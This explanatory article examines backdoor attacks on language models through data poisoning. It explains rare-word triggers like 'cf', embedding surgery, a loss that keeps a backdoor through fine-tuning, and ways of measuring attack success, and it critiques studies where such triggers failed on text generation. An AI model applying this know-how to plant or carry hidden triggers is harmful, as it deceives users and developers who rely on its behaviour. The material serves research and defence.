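# Why rare-word backdoor triggers that work on classification can fail on text generation

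## Backdoors, rare-word triggers and the two kinds of task

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A language model takes in text and returns either a label or more text, and its trigger can be a word, a phrase or a pattern such as an unusual sentence structure. On inputs without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a clean one, so a user who tests it on ordinary examples has little reason to suspect it. When the trigger is present, the model returns the label or text the attacker wants, called the target output.

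Attackers commonly plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. Each altered example pairs an input that contains the trigger with the target output. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Attackers have many opportunities because few developers handle every step themselves. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes outsourcing training and data hosting as a standard way to cut costs, and anyone who downloads a finished model relies on whoever trained it.

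### Two poisoned examples

Suppose a company trains a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using reviews with correct labels. An attacker takes a negative review containing the phrase "lifeless movie", inserts the meaningless token "cf" before "lifeless", and changes the label to "positive". Once the training data contain enough such examples, "cf" predicts the positive label regardless of the rest of the review. *BITE* (2022), a paper on a related attack, describes the result as a spurious correlation between trigger words and the target label, since the link exists only because the attacker created it.

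*Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a summarisation attack that uses a news article about a Welsh charity for people leaving prison. The correct summary is a single sentence about the "chronic" need for more housing for them. The attacker adds a sentence about the planet Mars to the start of the article and replaces the summary with a medical passage on tumour lysis syndrome. A model trained on enough of these pairs should still summarise ordinary news correctly but produce the medical passage whenever the Mars sentence appears. The trigger is a full sentence rather than the two letters used in the film-review attack.

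Some data poisoning involves no trigger. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), researchers contaminated 10% of a news-summarisation dataset with summaries whose emotional tone they had inverted, and the resulting model described earthquake victims as "enjoying outdoor camping experiences". A tester has some chance of noticing this kind of damage because it appears on ordinary inputs, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until the attacker uses it.

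### The origin in image recognition

The practice began with image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They checked that this corner was dark in the clean images, so that none would set off the backdoor by accident. Then they added copies of training images with the pixel switched on and the label changed, for instance from 1 to 5, and retrained the network. They repeated the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of the triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

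Gu and his co-authors next backdoored a street-sign classifier, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network misclassified it with 95% confidence. They then retrained part of the network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor weakened but still lowered accuracy from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on triggered ones. Whether a backdoor survives the user's own training became a central problem when researchers began to study backdoors in text models.

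### How a language model processes a word

The rare-word attack exploits particular parts of a language model, so a short account of those parts is necessary.

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a long or unusual word may become several. Punctuation marks are tokens too. The string "cf" is a token that rarely appears in ordinary prose.

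Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the token inside the model. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens used in similar ways, such as "great" and "amazing", tend to end up with similar embeddings. Because each token has its own embedding, an attacker can change the one for "cf" without changing any others.

Attention is how the model combines information from different positions in the text. At each position, it computes weights over the positions available to it and takes a weighted average of what they hold. It does this many times in parallel at every layer. Lyu (2025), in the dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that attention in backdoored classifiers shifts towards the trigger token when it is in the sentence. In one example, part of the model that had given most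 weight to "brilliant" in a clean review gave it to the trigger word "entirely" instead. One token can thus outweigh the words that express the reviewer's opinion.

Models that write text do so by next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The probability of an entire output y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for an input x is therefore a product of single steps:

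P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of the correct token at each step. If an attacker has replaced the correct text with a target output, it raises the probability of each token in that output instead.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, after a long first stage (pre-training) on general text. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter-efficient methods freeze the original weights and train a small addition, typically 1% of the model's size or less. Prefix-tuning, the method that Jiang and colleagues attacked, is one of these and learns only a few added vectors at each layer. Whether fine-tuning is full or parameter-efficient, each training step changes a number according to its gradient, which measures how the error would change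 if that number changed. The embedding of a token that never occurs in the fine-tuning data gets practically no gradient, so it barely changes.

### Why attackers on classifiers chose rare words

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes an attack that uses rare words as triggers. The attacker does not alter the victim's data, but publishes a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes all its weights on clean examples. A common word such as "the" would make a poor trigger because it would activate the backdoor on unrelated inputs, exposing the attack, and because fine-tuning would probably overwrite whatever the attacker had attached to it. A rare word largely avoids both problems. It also has few existing associations for the poisoned examples to overcome, and changing its embedding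 does little harm to the model's performance on normal inputs, which rarely contain it.

One of the method's two parts, "embedding surgery", takes place before the poisoned training. Kurita and colleagues used a simple classifier to find ten words strongly linked to the target label, then replaced the trigger's embedding with the average of those words' embeddings. When "cf" appears in a review, the rest of the network then receives an embedding that resembles those of positive words.

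The other part protects the backdoor against the victim's fine-tuning. Call the error on the poisoned examples L_P and the error on the victim's task L_FT. If their gradients point in opposing directions, each of the victim's training steps undoes some of the attacker's work. The attacker therefore trains the model to minimise

L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where ∇ stands for the gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero as long as the two gradients do not conflict, and it grows as they pull apart.

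The researchers tested this on BERT, a widely used model at the time, with "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers. With a single trigger inserted into each short film-review sentence, the fine-tuned model labelled 100% of the negative sentences as positive. Its accuracy on clean sentences was 92.3%, against 92.9% for a model without a backdoor. For the "lifeless movie" sentence, the model's confidence in a positive label rose from 0.10% to 100%. The position of the trigger hardly mattered, as five runs with different random positions all gave 100%. The attack also worked when the attacker had no access to the victim's dataset and used reviews from another source instead.

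These percentages are attack success rates, which the paper calls "label flip rates". They measure how often triggered test inputs give the target label, counting only inputs whose true label is different. On detection of offensive posts the rate was again 100%, with more than one trigger word in these longer texts. The full method got just under 58% of spam emails past the filter. The paper conjectures that spam contains such strong signals that the trigger cannot easily outweigh them. Simple poisoning without the two refinements reached 97% on spam, but it made the filter perform so badly on clean email that any user would notice.

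Even on film reviews, the success rate depended on how the victim trained the model. It fell from 100% to 63% with a higher learning rate (larger training steps) and smaller batches of examples. "Cf" was a very effective trigger for classifiers under common settings, but it didn't always work.

Triggers don't have to be extremely rare either. Kurita and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and again reached 100%. *BFClass* (2021), a study of defences for text classifiers, compared triggers and concluded that medium-frequency words at random positions are arguably the best choice. Rare words also make sentences read badly, as a stray "cf" does. They still became the usual choice in the field. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) describes most earlier attacks on text as combinations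 of rare-word triggers and false labels, and *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses "cf" in its example of a poisoned training set.

### Classification and generation

Nearly all of that experience comes from classification, in which the model chooses one label from a short fixed list (positive or negative, spam or legitimate mail). A classifier such as BERT condenses the input into one vector, computes a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. The attacker has only one decision to change, and testers can count how often it changes.

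In text generation, the model outputs a sequence of tokens. In summarisation, for example, it receives an article, a bill or another long document and writes a short account of the main points. In text completion, it receives the beginning of a text and continues it. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) gives email autocompletion as an everyday example. In the version that Jiang and colleagues tested, the input is often a paragraph whose last sentence is incomplete, and the model must finish that sentence and then continue in a similar way.

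Text generation has no fixed list of permitted answers. Two good summaries of one article may share few phrases, and a model that picks its tokens partly at random can produce different summaries on different runs. In *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, an earlier version of the same work, Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023) point out that this makes it less clear what counts as a false label. On a sentiment task the attacker just flips "negative" to "positive", but on a summarization task the attacker has to decide what the wrong output should be. It could be the correct summary with every figure changed to zero, the correct summary with insults between the sentences, or a passage on an unrelated subject, as in the Mars example.

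Research on text generation took the rare-word trigger from work on classification, but gave the attacker less control. Kurita's attacker trains the model, can edit an embedding directly, and puts triggers in half of the examples used for poisoning. In the summarisation and completion experiments, the attacker can only put altered examples into someone else's fine-tuning data, at poison rates of 10% or less, and doesn't control the training. Any comparison between the two bodies of work has to allow for this difference. Still, the trigger "cf" was nearly perfect on short reviews, while the same trigger had little or no effect in the prefix-tuning experiments of Jiang and colleagues.

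## How an attack's success is measured when the output is free text

Kurita and colleagues counted flipped labels, while Jiang and colleagues searched generated text for medical terms. This difference may partly explain why the first study reported a success rate of 100% and the second almost 0%, because an unsuitable measure can make a working backdoor look like a failure.

For classification, two numbers are enough. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, gives the usual formulas:

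attack success rate = successful triggered outputs / all triggered inputs × 100%

clean accuracy = correct predictions on clean inputs / all clean inputs × 100%

When the outputs are labels, a program can check whether an attack succeeded and whether an answer is correct by comparing one word with another, but when they are text, someone has to decide what "successful" and "correct" mean. Suppose the attacker wants the model to produce a two-sentence passage on tumour lysis syndrome, and the model writes only the first sentence, or writes an ordinary summary and then adds the passage. Either output could reasonably count as a success or a failure.

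A "correct" output is also hard to define, because generated text can be partly right, which a yes-or-no accuracy score captures poorly. Jiang and colleagues reproduce a news story about a computer programmer who bought a failing comedy club in Texas and made it profitable. Given the story without a trigger, one of their poisoned models wrote that, according to a report, the US comedy club "is a new golden age". The sentence has the right subject and sounds like a news summary, but it doesn't convey what happened.

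### ROUGE, perplexity and Target Match

Researchers who work on summarisation usually score a summary with ROUGE, which measures how much of its wording overlaps with a reference text. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. The version of ROUGE-1 that reproduces the examples in Jiang's paper is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the output + words in the reference)

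The word-overlap score runs from 0, when two texts share no words, to 1, when all their words match. Even good summaries score well below 1. In Jiang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, prefix-tuned models without a backdoor averaged 0.49 on summaries of US congressional bills and 0.27 on one-sentence news summaries. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs the poisoned model to score about the same as a model without a backdoor on clean inputs.

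Text completion has no single reference to compare with, so researchers use perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. For a text of m tokens w₁, …, wₘ, *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, defines it as

perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₘ)^(−1/m)

Lower perplexity is better. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 25, the perplexity is 25, which is close to what Jiang's completion models scored on ordinary Wikipedia text.

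Neither measure was designed for backdoors, so Jiang and colleagues proposed one that was. The attacker, or the tester, picks a set T of phrases from the target output that would hardly ever occur otherwise. For a set D of test inputs x, where M(x) is the model's output,

Target Match(D) = (1/|D|) × Σₓ [ (number of phrases in T that appear in M(x)) / |T| ]

In the 2023 experiments, T held 12 medical terms from the tumour passage. If the output for one triggered input contains 9 of these terms and the output for another contains none, Target Match over the two is (9/12 + 0/12) / 2 = 0.375. Outputs with 5 and 4 of the terms would also give 0.375, so the average doesn't distinguish one nearly complete success from two partial ones.

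Testers compute Target Match once on triggered inputs, where a high value means the attack works, and once on clean inputs. A high value on clean inputs means the backdoor activates without its trigger, which would expose it. Because the attack uses rare medical terms, chance matches add almost nothing to either score. Models trained on unpoisoned data scored 0.0001 or less.

### Where word overlap misleads

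Jiang and colleagues constructed several examples to show how ROUGE, computed between the model's output and the attacker's target, can mismeasure an attack's success.

In one example, the attacker wants every triggered summary to begin "The following news is fake:" and then continue with the correct summary. For an article about a Welsh charity, the correct summary has 17 words, so the target has 22. If the attack fails completely and the model writes only the correct summary, all 17 of its words still appear in the target, and ROUGE-1 is 2 × 17 / (17 + 22) = 0.87. In another example, the attacker wants every number in a sentence about the 1896 Olympics replaced by 0.1234, but the model leaves the numbers out. This failed attack has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.91. With "The following news is fake" and "0.1234" as the target phrases, Target Match is 0 in both cases.

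The same overlap can hide a backdoor that activates without its trigger. If the model put "The following news is fake:" in front of the charity summary when no trigger was present, a reader would notice. But the output's ROUGE-1 against the correct summary would again be 0.87, far above what a normal model achieves on news. Target Match on clean inputs would be 1, which would reveal the defect.

In text completion, by contrast, a successful attack can get a low ROUGE-1 score. In one example, an email about a pension plan breaks off mid-sentence. The poisoned model finishes the sentence in 24 words and then produces the attacker's 8-word target exactly. Target Match is 1, but ROUGE-1 is 2 × 8 / (32 + 8) = 0.4, less than half of what the two failures received.

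Overlap with a target text can also be a poor measure of success when the attacker would accept many different outputs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, scored attacks with BLEU, another measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 100 and compares sequences of up to four words. One of their triggers was an unusual sentence structure. With the largest share of poisoned data they tried, this attack scored 99.9 in English-to-German translation and 3.9 in dialogue. The low dialogue score is weak evidence of how often the model was abusive, because each poisoned conversation had its own abusive reply as the target, taken from film subtitles, and a model that answered with a different insult would score almost zero. Even the normal dialogue model scored only 1.9 on clean conversations.

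### What later studies count as success

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the term "attack success rate", but they differ in what they count as a success.

The strictest test is exact match, which counts a triggered output as a success only if it is identical to the attacker's target. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, where they trained models to describe Java functions in plain English and set one fixed sentence as the target. They also report a false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that produce the target, and use BLEU to check ordinary descriptions. They consider generation a better test bed than classification in one respect, because a clean model would almost never produce the target sentence by accident, whereas a classifier can give the attacker's label by mistake.

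Exact match suits a model that writes one short sentence and stops, but it would be a poor choice for Jiang's completion task. In an example from the 2024 paper, a GPT-2 model received a triggered email about an Enron employment contract and wrote the whole tumour passage, then repeated the passage's second sentence until the output broke off. Exact match would count this output as a failure because of the repetition, even though it contains the whole passage.

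A looser test checks whether the output contains a particular string, which is close to Target Match with a single phrase. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) uses both kinds of test. When the model has to say whether code is vulnerable, the attack succeeds if the model answers with the label "safe". When the model has to write a comment on the code, the attack succeeds if the comment includes the attacker's web address. A separate model, GPT-5.2, grades the comments' quality from 0 to 1. The false-positive rate for comments is based on only 28 programs without the trigger, so one accidental activation would raise it by 3.6 percentage points.

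Other attackers want a certain kind of behaviour, whatever the wording. A common example is a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In some of its experiments, *Probe before You Talk* (2025) counts such an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "As a language model", so a garbled or useless reply also counts. Meeting this rule is much easier than making the model produce a dozen specified medical terms, so a 90% success rate on one task isn't comparable to a 90% Target Match on another.

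Judge models, which read an output and classify it, can handle varied wording. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used one in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* to test whether a backdoor passes from a "teacher" model to a "student" trained to imitate it. The teacher answered triggered requests with a fixed refusal sentence. The judge classified up to 85.5% of a student's triggered replies as refusals, although the student had seen no backdoor examples. Because the judge counts a refusal in any wording, this figure doesn't show how often the student reproduced the teacher's sentence. The paper reports exact match separately.

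Perplexity is still used, mainly to check that a model writes well when no attack is under way. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked words rather than writing from left to right. It counts an attack as successful when the output matches the target, and it uses a second, unmodified model to compute the perplexity of ordinary samples. This kind of perplexity couldn't measure the success of Jiang's attack, because a passage about tumours and a summary of a bill can both be fluent.

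### Whether the measure could explain the failure

Jiang and colleagues (2023) score the same attacks in several ways in their appendix, so the measures can be compared directly. For summarisation, one measure is an attack success rate adapted to text, which counts an output as a success if its ROUGE-1 against the target exceeds 0.8. For completion, they report "attack perplexity", the perplexity of a triggered input with the target output appended. A low value is meant to indicate a successful attack. The table shows a selection of these results. The trigger is always a description of Mars, the summaries are of congressional bills, and the completions are of Wikipedia text.

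| Task and training | Poison rate and trigger position | ROUGE-1 against target | Share above 0.8 | Target Match | Attack perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, prefix-tuning | 1%, random | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Summarisation, prefix-tuning | 10%, random | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 | not reported |
| Summarisation, prefix-tuning | 1%, start | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | not reported |
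| Completion, full fine-tuning | no poisoning | 0.04 | not reported | 0.00 | 36.5 |
| Completion, full fine-tuning | 1%, start | 0.07 | not reported | 0.00 | 11.8 |
| Completion, prefix-tuning | 5%, start | 0.21 | not reported | 0.98 | 11.4 |

In summarisation, the measures agree whether the attack fails, half works or succeeds. Target Match is an average over phrases and the threshold rate is a count of whole outputs, so they could differ widely if the model often wrote only part of the passage. When the attack half works, they are almost equal, which suggests that each output contained either the whole passage or none of it. The reported ROUGE-1 score of 0.67 is consistent with this. An ordinary summary scores about 0.09 against the tumour passage because the two share words such as "and" and "to". If 63% of outputs score 1 and the rest score 0.09, the average is 0.67.

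The agreement depends on the target. The target passage here is the same for every input and has nothing to do with bills, so the overlap that spoiled the "fake news" example cannot arise. The low score for "cf" on this task therefore reflects a real failure of the attack. Under prefix-tuning, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a model with no backdoor. When Jiang and colleagues trained all the weights, the attack scored perfectly on the same measure.

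For text completion, the last row of the table shows a very successful attack, with 98% of the target phrases present on average, but a ROUGE-1 of only 0.21. The score is low because the outputs are much longer than the target passage. The tumour passage has about 41 words, so an output that copies it perfectly scores above 0.8 only if it contains no more than 20 other words. Outputs of about 350 words that include the whole passage would score about 0.21, and the models could write up to 500 tokens. Under the 0.8 threshold used for summarisation, this attack would have counted as a failure.

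Attack perplexity errs in the opposite direction, making a failed attack look successful. With 1% of the data poisoned, full fine-tuning lowered it from 36.5 to 11.8, nearly the value for the successful attack, but the model practically never produced the target. This was partly because the model had learned the tumour passage without tying it to the trigger. When the researchers attached the passage to inputs with no trigger, perplexity was almost as low, at 13.0. Averaging over all the tokens also hides whether the model would choose the passage's opening tokens over a normal continuation, which it must do to produce the passage at all. In a text of 512 tokens, the length of the Wikipedia samples, cutting the probability of one token from nearly 1 to 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 2%.

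For the "cf" attacks on completion, Jiang and colleagues used Target Match, which ignores any extra text around the target. The low scores therefore mean that the medical terms were mostly missing from the outputs, and can't be explained by the model finishing the user's sentence first. A Target Match near zero is good evidence that the attacker did not get the text, but weaker evidence that the model learned nothing about the trigger, because a weak backdoor can make the target more likely without making it likely enough to appear. Whether the target appears also depends on how randomly the software picks tokens, which Wang and colleagues varied. When only 0.05% of the training data were poisoned, the most random setting cut the success rate of two kinds of trigger on one model to nearly half of what it was with no randomness. At poison rates of 0.5% and 5%, the success rate stayed above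 94% at every setting.

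## The experiments in which a single rare word failed

Jiang and colleagues tried "cf" on text generation twice. They reported a short test on one dataset in an appendix to the 2023 paper. In 2024, they ran a larger test on four datasets and compared "cf" with the Mars trigger. The larger test is the main evidence that a rare word can fail on text generation.

### Four datasets and two models

Two of the datasets are for summarisation. Billsum contains bills from the US Congress, each with a summary. Xsum contains news articles, including the one about the Welsh prison charity, each with a one-sentence summary. The full xsum training set is very large, so the researchers used only enough of it to make a training set five times the size of the test set.

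They fine-tuned T5-small, a model with about 60 million weights, on both datasets. Its encoder processes the input, and each position can use information from every other position. Its decoder then writes the summary token by token.

The other two datasets are for text completion. Wikitext consists of Wikipedia articles rated "good" or "featured", and aeslc consists of emails between employees of the energy company Enron. In the 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe cutting the Wikipedia text into blocks of 512 tokens and keeping the first 128 tokens of each email, leaving out shorter emails. The model for both datasets was GPT-2, which has only a decoder, so the same layers process the input and generate the continuation, and each position can draw only on earlier ones.

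The experiments used only T5-small for summarisation and only GPT-2 for completion, so a difference in results between the two tasks could just as well be due to the models.

The table gives the size of each dataset, the approximate number of poisoned training examples at the main test's 5% poison rate, and the length of the Mars trigger.

| Dataset | Text | Training examples | Test examples | Poisoned examples at 5% | Mars trigger |
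|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | US bills | 18,949 | 3,269 | just under 1,000 | 50 words |
| xsum | news articles | 56,670 | 11,334 | just under 3,000 | 13 words |
| wikitext | Wikipedia passages | 9,321 | 1,102 | just under 500 | 7 words |
| aeslc | Enron emails | 5,884 | 810 | about 300 | 3 words |

### Triggers, target and training

In each poisoned example, the trigger came at the very start of the input and the tumour passage replaced the correct output. The researchers adjusted the Mars trigger to each dataset so that it was always between 3% and 4% as long as the average input. It was three sentences on the planet's position, colour and size for bills, and "Mars fourth planet" for emails. The rare-word trigger was a single "cf" in every dataset, so the two triggers differed in both length and wording. Other experiments in the paper separated the effects of length and wording by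 repeating "cf" many times.

The victim's training method was prefix-tuning with m virtual tokens. If a layer of the original model works on the vectors h₁, …, h_T for a text of T tokens, the same layer after prefix-tuning works on

φ₁, …, φₘ, h₁, …, h_T

where the φ vectors belong to the virtual tokens and each layer has its own set. Training adjusts φ to increase

log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ, φ)

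for each token yᵢ of the desired output, and leaves the original weights θ as they were. Whatever the model learns about the trigger has to fit into φ.

Jiang and colleagues used seven values of m, from 20 to 80 in steps of ten. They reasoned that a larger m, which adds trainable parameters, might help the model distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones and retain what the trigger stands for. T5-small went through its training data ten times and GPT-2 twenty times. In its ten passes, T5-small processed bills beginning with "cf" more than 9,000 times, so too little exposure to the trigger can't explain the failure on bills.

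In the text of the 2024 paper, the researchers do not state how many times they trained a model for each of the 56 combinations of four datasets, two triggers and seven values of m. In 2023 they averaged three runs, which could differ a great deal. With 50 virtual tokens and the Mars trigger at the start of 5% of the emails, Target Match averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so a single run could have looked like a near-perfect attack or a mediocre one.

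### How "cf" compared with the Mars trigger

The result on bills is the clearest. With "cf" as the trigger, Target Match on triggered inputs was around 0 for all seven numbers of virtual tokens tested. With the Mars trigger, it rose from 20% at 20 virtual tokens to nearly 100% above 40. The two attacks used the same model, training method, poison rate and target output.

On emails, "cf" scored well below the Mars trigger. The Mars trigger for emails has only three ordinary words, but it reached almost 100% with 80 virtual tokens.

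The 2024 paper is inconsistent about the results for news and Wikipedia. On one of these datasets "cf" scored around 0, and on the other it scored higher but still far below the Mars trigger. According to the text, Wikipedia was the dataset with the score around 0, but the graphs cited for the scores around 0 are the ones for bills and news. If the graphs are correct, "cf" failed completely on both summarisation datasets and only partly on both completion datasets. If the text is correct, each task had one complete failure and one partial one. Either way, "cf" did much worse than the Mars trigger on all four datasets.

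A low score for "cf" is informative only where another trigger succeeds. With 20 virtual tokens, the Mars trigger also scored 0% on emails, so a failure of "cf" at that setting is not evidence about rare words in particular. Jiang and colleagues found a similar case in 2023. When they used prefix-tuning and placed a Mars sentence at the start of 1% of the news articles, Target Match was 0.0001, but it rose to 0.9988 at 5%. An attack can go from near-total failure to near-perfect success between two poison rates, and "cf" may need a higher poison rate than a sentence does.

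The 2023 appendix test did not reach that threshold. It used T5-small on bills, with "cf" at the start of the input, and the attack on the prefix-tuned model failed even at a poison rate of 10%, twice that of the later test. ROUGE-2 is a useful measure of how completely it failed, because an ordinary summary of a bill shares almost no word pairs with the tumour passage. A model without a backdoor scored 0.0003, and the "cf" model scored 0.033. In the paper's other attacks on bills, ROUGE-2 is nearly equal to Target Match (0.6322 and 0.6323 in one case, 0.0391 and 0.0382 in another), so the "cf" model probably wrote the passage for about 3 in 100 triggered bills.

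Even this 3% is poor evidence that the model responded to "cf". One training example in ten had the passage as its output, so a model that had not learned the trigger might still produce the passage occasionally. Ruling this out would require the rate on clean bills, which the appendix does not give.

### The medical passage on clean inputs

The 2024 test does include that rate, and it shows that "cf" not only failed but also made the backdoor easier to notice. On bills, with more than 40 virtual tokens, Target Match on clean inputs was above 10% with "cf" and almost 0 with the Mars trigger. If each output contained either the whole passage or none of it, as seems to have been the case on bills in 2023, the model produced a paragraph about tumours for more than 320 of the 3,269 clean test bills. Any user who tried it on a few dozen bills would probably have noticed.

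The clean summaries also got worse. On both bills and news, the models trained with "cf" consistently scored lower on ROUGE-1 for clean inputs than the models trained with the Mars trigger, which scored between 0.43 and 0.46 on bills. In the appendix test, the prefix-tuned "cf" model also scored lower on clean bills, with 0.44 compared to 0.46 for the Mars trigger at the same poison rate and 0.49 with no poisoning.

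On bills, these two side effects may largely be the same effect. A tumour passage written in place of a summary scores about 0.09. If a model that normally scores 0.45 writes the passage for one clean bill in ten, its average falls to about 0.41, even if its other summaries are no worse.

The model has to learn both a passage and when to write it from the poisoned examples. The passage is easy to learn because it is identical in nearly 1,000 examples, but learning when to write it is harder because a poisoned bill differs from an ordinary one only in its first token. T5-small learned both with the Mars trigger, but with "cf" it could write the passage in full without having learned when to do so. Jiang and colleagues suggest much the same, describing the model as confused about which inputs contain the trigger.

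However, confusion doesn't fully explain the scores. A triggered test bill is a clean test bill with the single token "cf" added, so a model unaffected by "cf" should write the passage about equally often with and without it. The reported scores are around 0 with "cf" and above 10% without it. "Around 0" may loosely cover a few per cent, which would narrow the gap without closing it. The model may instead have detected "cf" but learned the wrong response to it. The paper doesn't discuss the difference. If the model did respond to "cf" in any way, its failure can't be due entirely to the trigger being too small to detect.

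### The claim and what was tested

The introduction to the 2024 paper lists among its main conclusions that rare-word triggers do exceptionally well on classification but are "ineffective in NLG tasks". NLG stands for natural language generation, so the claim as written covers every kind of text generation. The results section makes a weaker claim in one place, that a single "cf" "can be ineffective" or lead to very low success. The abstract does not mention rare words.

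The broad version of the claim goes beyond the evidence. The table in Jiang and colleagues' 2023 appendix shows "cf" working perfectly on the same model and dataset under full fine-tuning, even though the appendix is titled "Simple Trigger Does Not Work". The 2024 experiments all used prefix-tuning, so they don't repeat or overturn that result.

The experiments are also narrow in other respects. T5-small was already a small model when the paper appeared, and the paper mentions models with hundreds of billions of weights. The researchers tested one rare word, "cf", whereas Kurita and colleagues had used five. They do not report how often "cf" already occurs in their datasets, although "cf." is a common abbreviation for "compare" and could well appear in Wikipedia articles. If it does, the model would partly learn from the clean examples to ignore it.

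Jiang and colleagues also tested only one of the three attacker goals they list, replacing the correct output with something unrelated. The other two are altering its meaning (for instance by changing every number to zero) and inserting insults or false statements into it. A target that keeps most of the correct summary might be easier to associate with "cf", because the model would have to change only a few words, or harder, because those words would differ from one input to the next. The experiments provide no evidence for either possibility.

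The most important gap is that the researchers did not train any classifiers. To contrast classification with generation, they rely on earlier publications, chiefly one by Kurita and colleagues, in which the attacker had far more control over training. They also cite a 2022 attack by Wei Du and co-authors in which "cf" worked on classifiers that used prompt-tuning, another parameter-efficient method. That is some reason to doubt that freezing the model is enough on its own to make a rare word fail. But it doesn't show whether "cf" would have worked on T5-small if the model had been classifying film reviews, with a 5% poison rate and 50 virtual tokens. This experiment would have been easy to add, since T5-small handles classification as well as generation. If "cf" had failed on classification too, text generation could not be the cause.

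In the 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues also discuss the attacks by Sun and colleagues on translation and dialogue, and remark that they tried some of the same techniques on other tasks without success. They don't specify the techniques, tasks or scores, so this is thin evidence and can't show whether a rare word was the problem.

### Publication and replication

Jiang and colleagues posted their paper online on 7 December 2023 and presented it eight days later at a workshop on backdoors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than papers in the main programme. As of September 2025, they had not revised the online version.

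Jiang and colleagues put their 2024 paper online on 17 July and replaced it with a revised version the next day. That was still the latest version in December 2025, and its entry listed no journal or conference. Reviewers often catch slips like the contradiction over news and Wikipedia.

The two papers are not independent. Five researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM Research wrote the first, and the same five wrote the second with Farhan Ahmed of IBM. Both tests of "cf" on bills used T5-small and the same tumour passage. Their agreement makes a chance result less likely, but a mistake in shared code or data preparation could affect both. The perfect score under full fine-tuning is some evidence against such a mistake, since it shows that the 2023 poisoned examples did contain a trigger the model could learn.

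A replication by another group would be most useful if it reported several runs per setting and exact scores with and without "cf" for every dataset. Those results would show which dataset had the second complete failure and whether the model really wrote the medical passage less often when the trigger was present.

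## Explanation one: the output is a sequence, not a label

An attacker only has to change one label to fool a classifier, but to attack text generation they have to make the model write dozens of specific tokens in order. This difference is the most obvious possible explanation for why "cf" worked on film reviews and failed on bills. Jiang and colleagues say generation is the harder kind of task because of its "much larger output space", but they don't directly attribute the failure of "cf" to this.

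This explanation looks strong at first because a passage of text starts with a much lower probability than a wrong label. Without the trigger, Kurita's model gave the wrong label for the "lifeless movie" review a probability of 0.10%, or 1 in 1,000, and the trigger only had to raise that above one half. Suppose an ordinary model would give each token of a 60-token passage a probability of 1 in 25, which is a high estimate for medical vocabulary in the summary of a bill. The probability of the whole passage would then be 1 in 25⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10⁸⁴.

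Normal answers also vary more, since a good writer could summarize one bill in many ways. Sun and colleagues distinguish translation, where the source sentence largely fixes the meaning of the output, from dialogue, where one remark allows many replies with different meanings. On this view, a trigger for text generation has to override many acceptable outputs, and a two-letter token may be too weak.

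### One loss against a sum of losses

The same difference appears in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier that should give the label c for an input x, the loss is

L = −log P(c | x)

For a model that should write the target output y₁, …, yₙ, the loss has one term for each token:

L = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Trigger Where It Hurts* (2025) describes an automatic search for effective triggers, and its scoring reflects the same difference. For classification, the score depends on how far a trigger moves the model towards the target label. For generation, the score is the likelihood of the whole target sequence.

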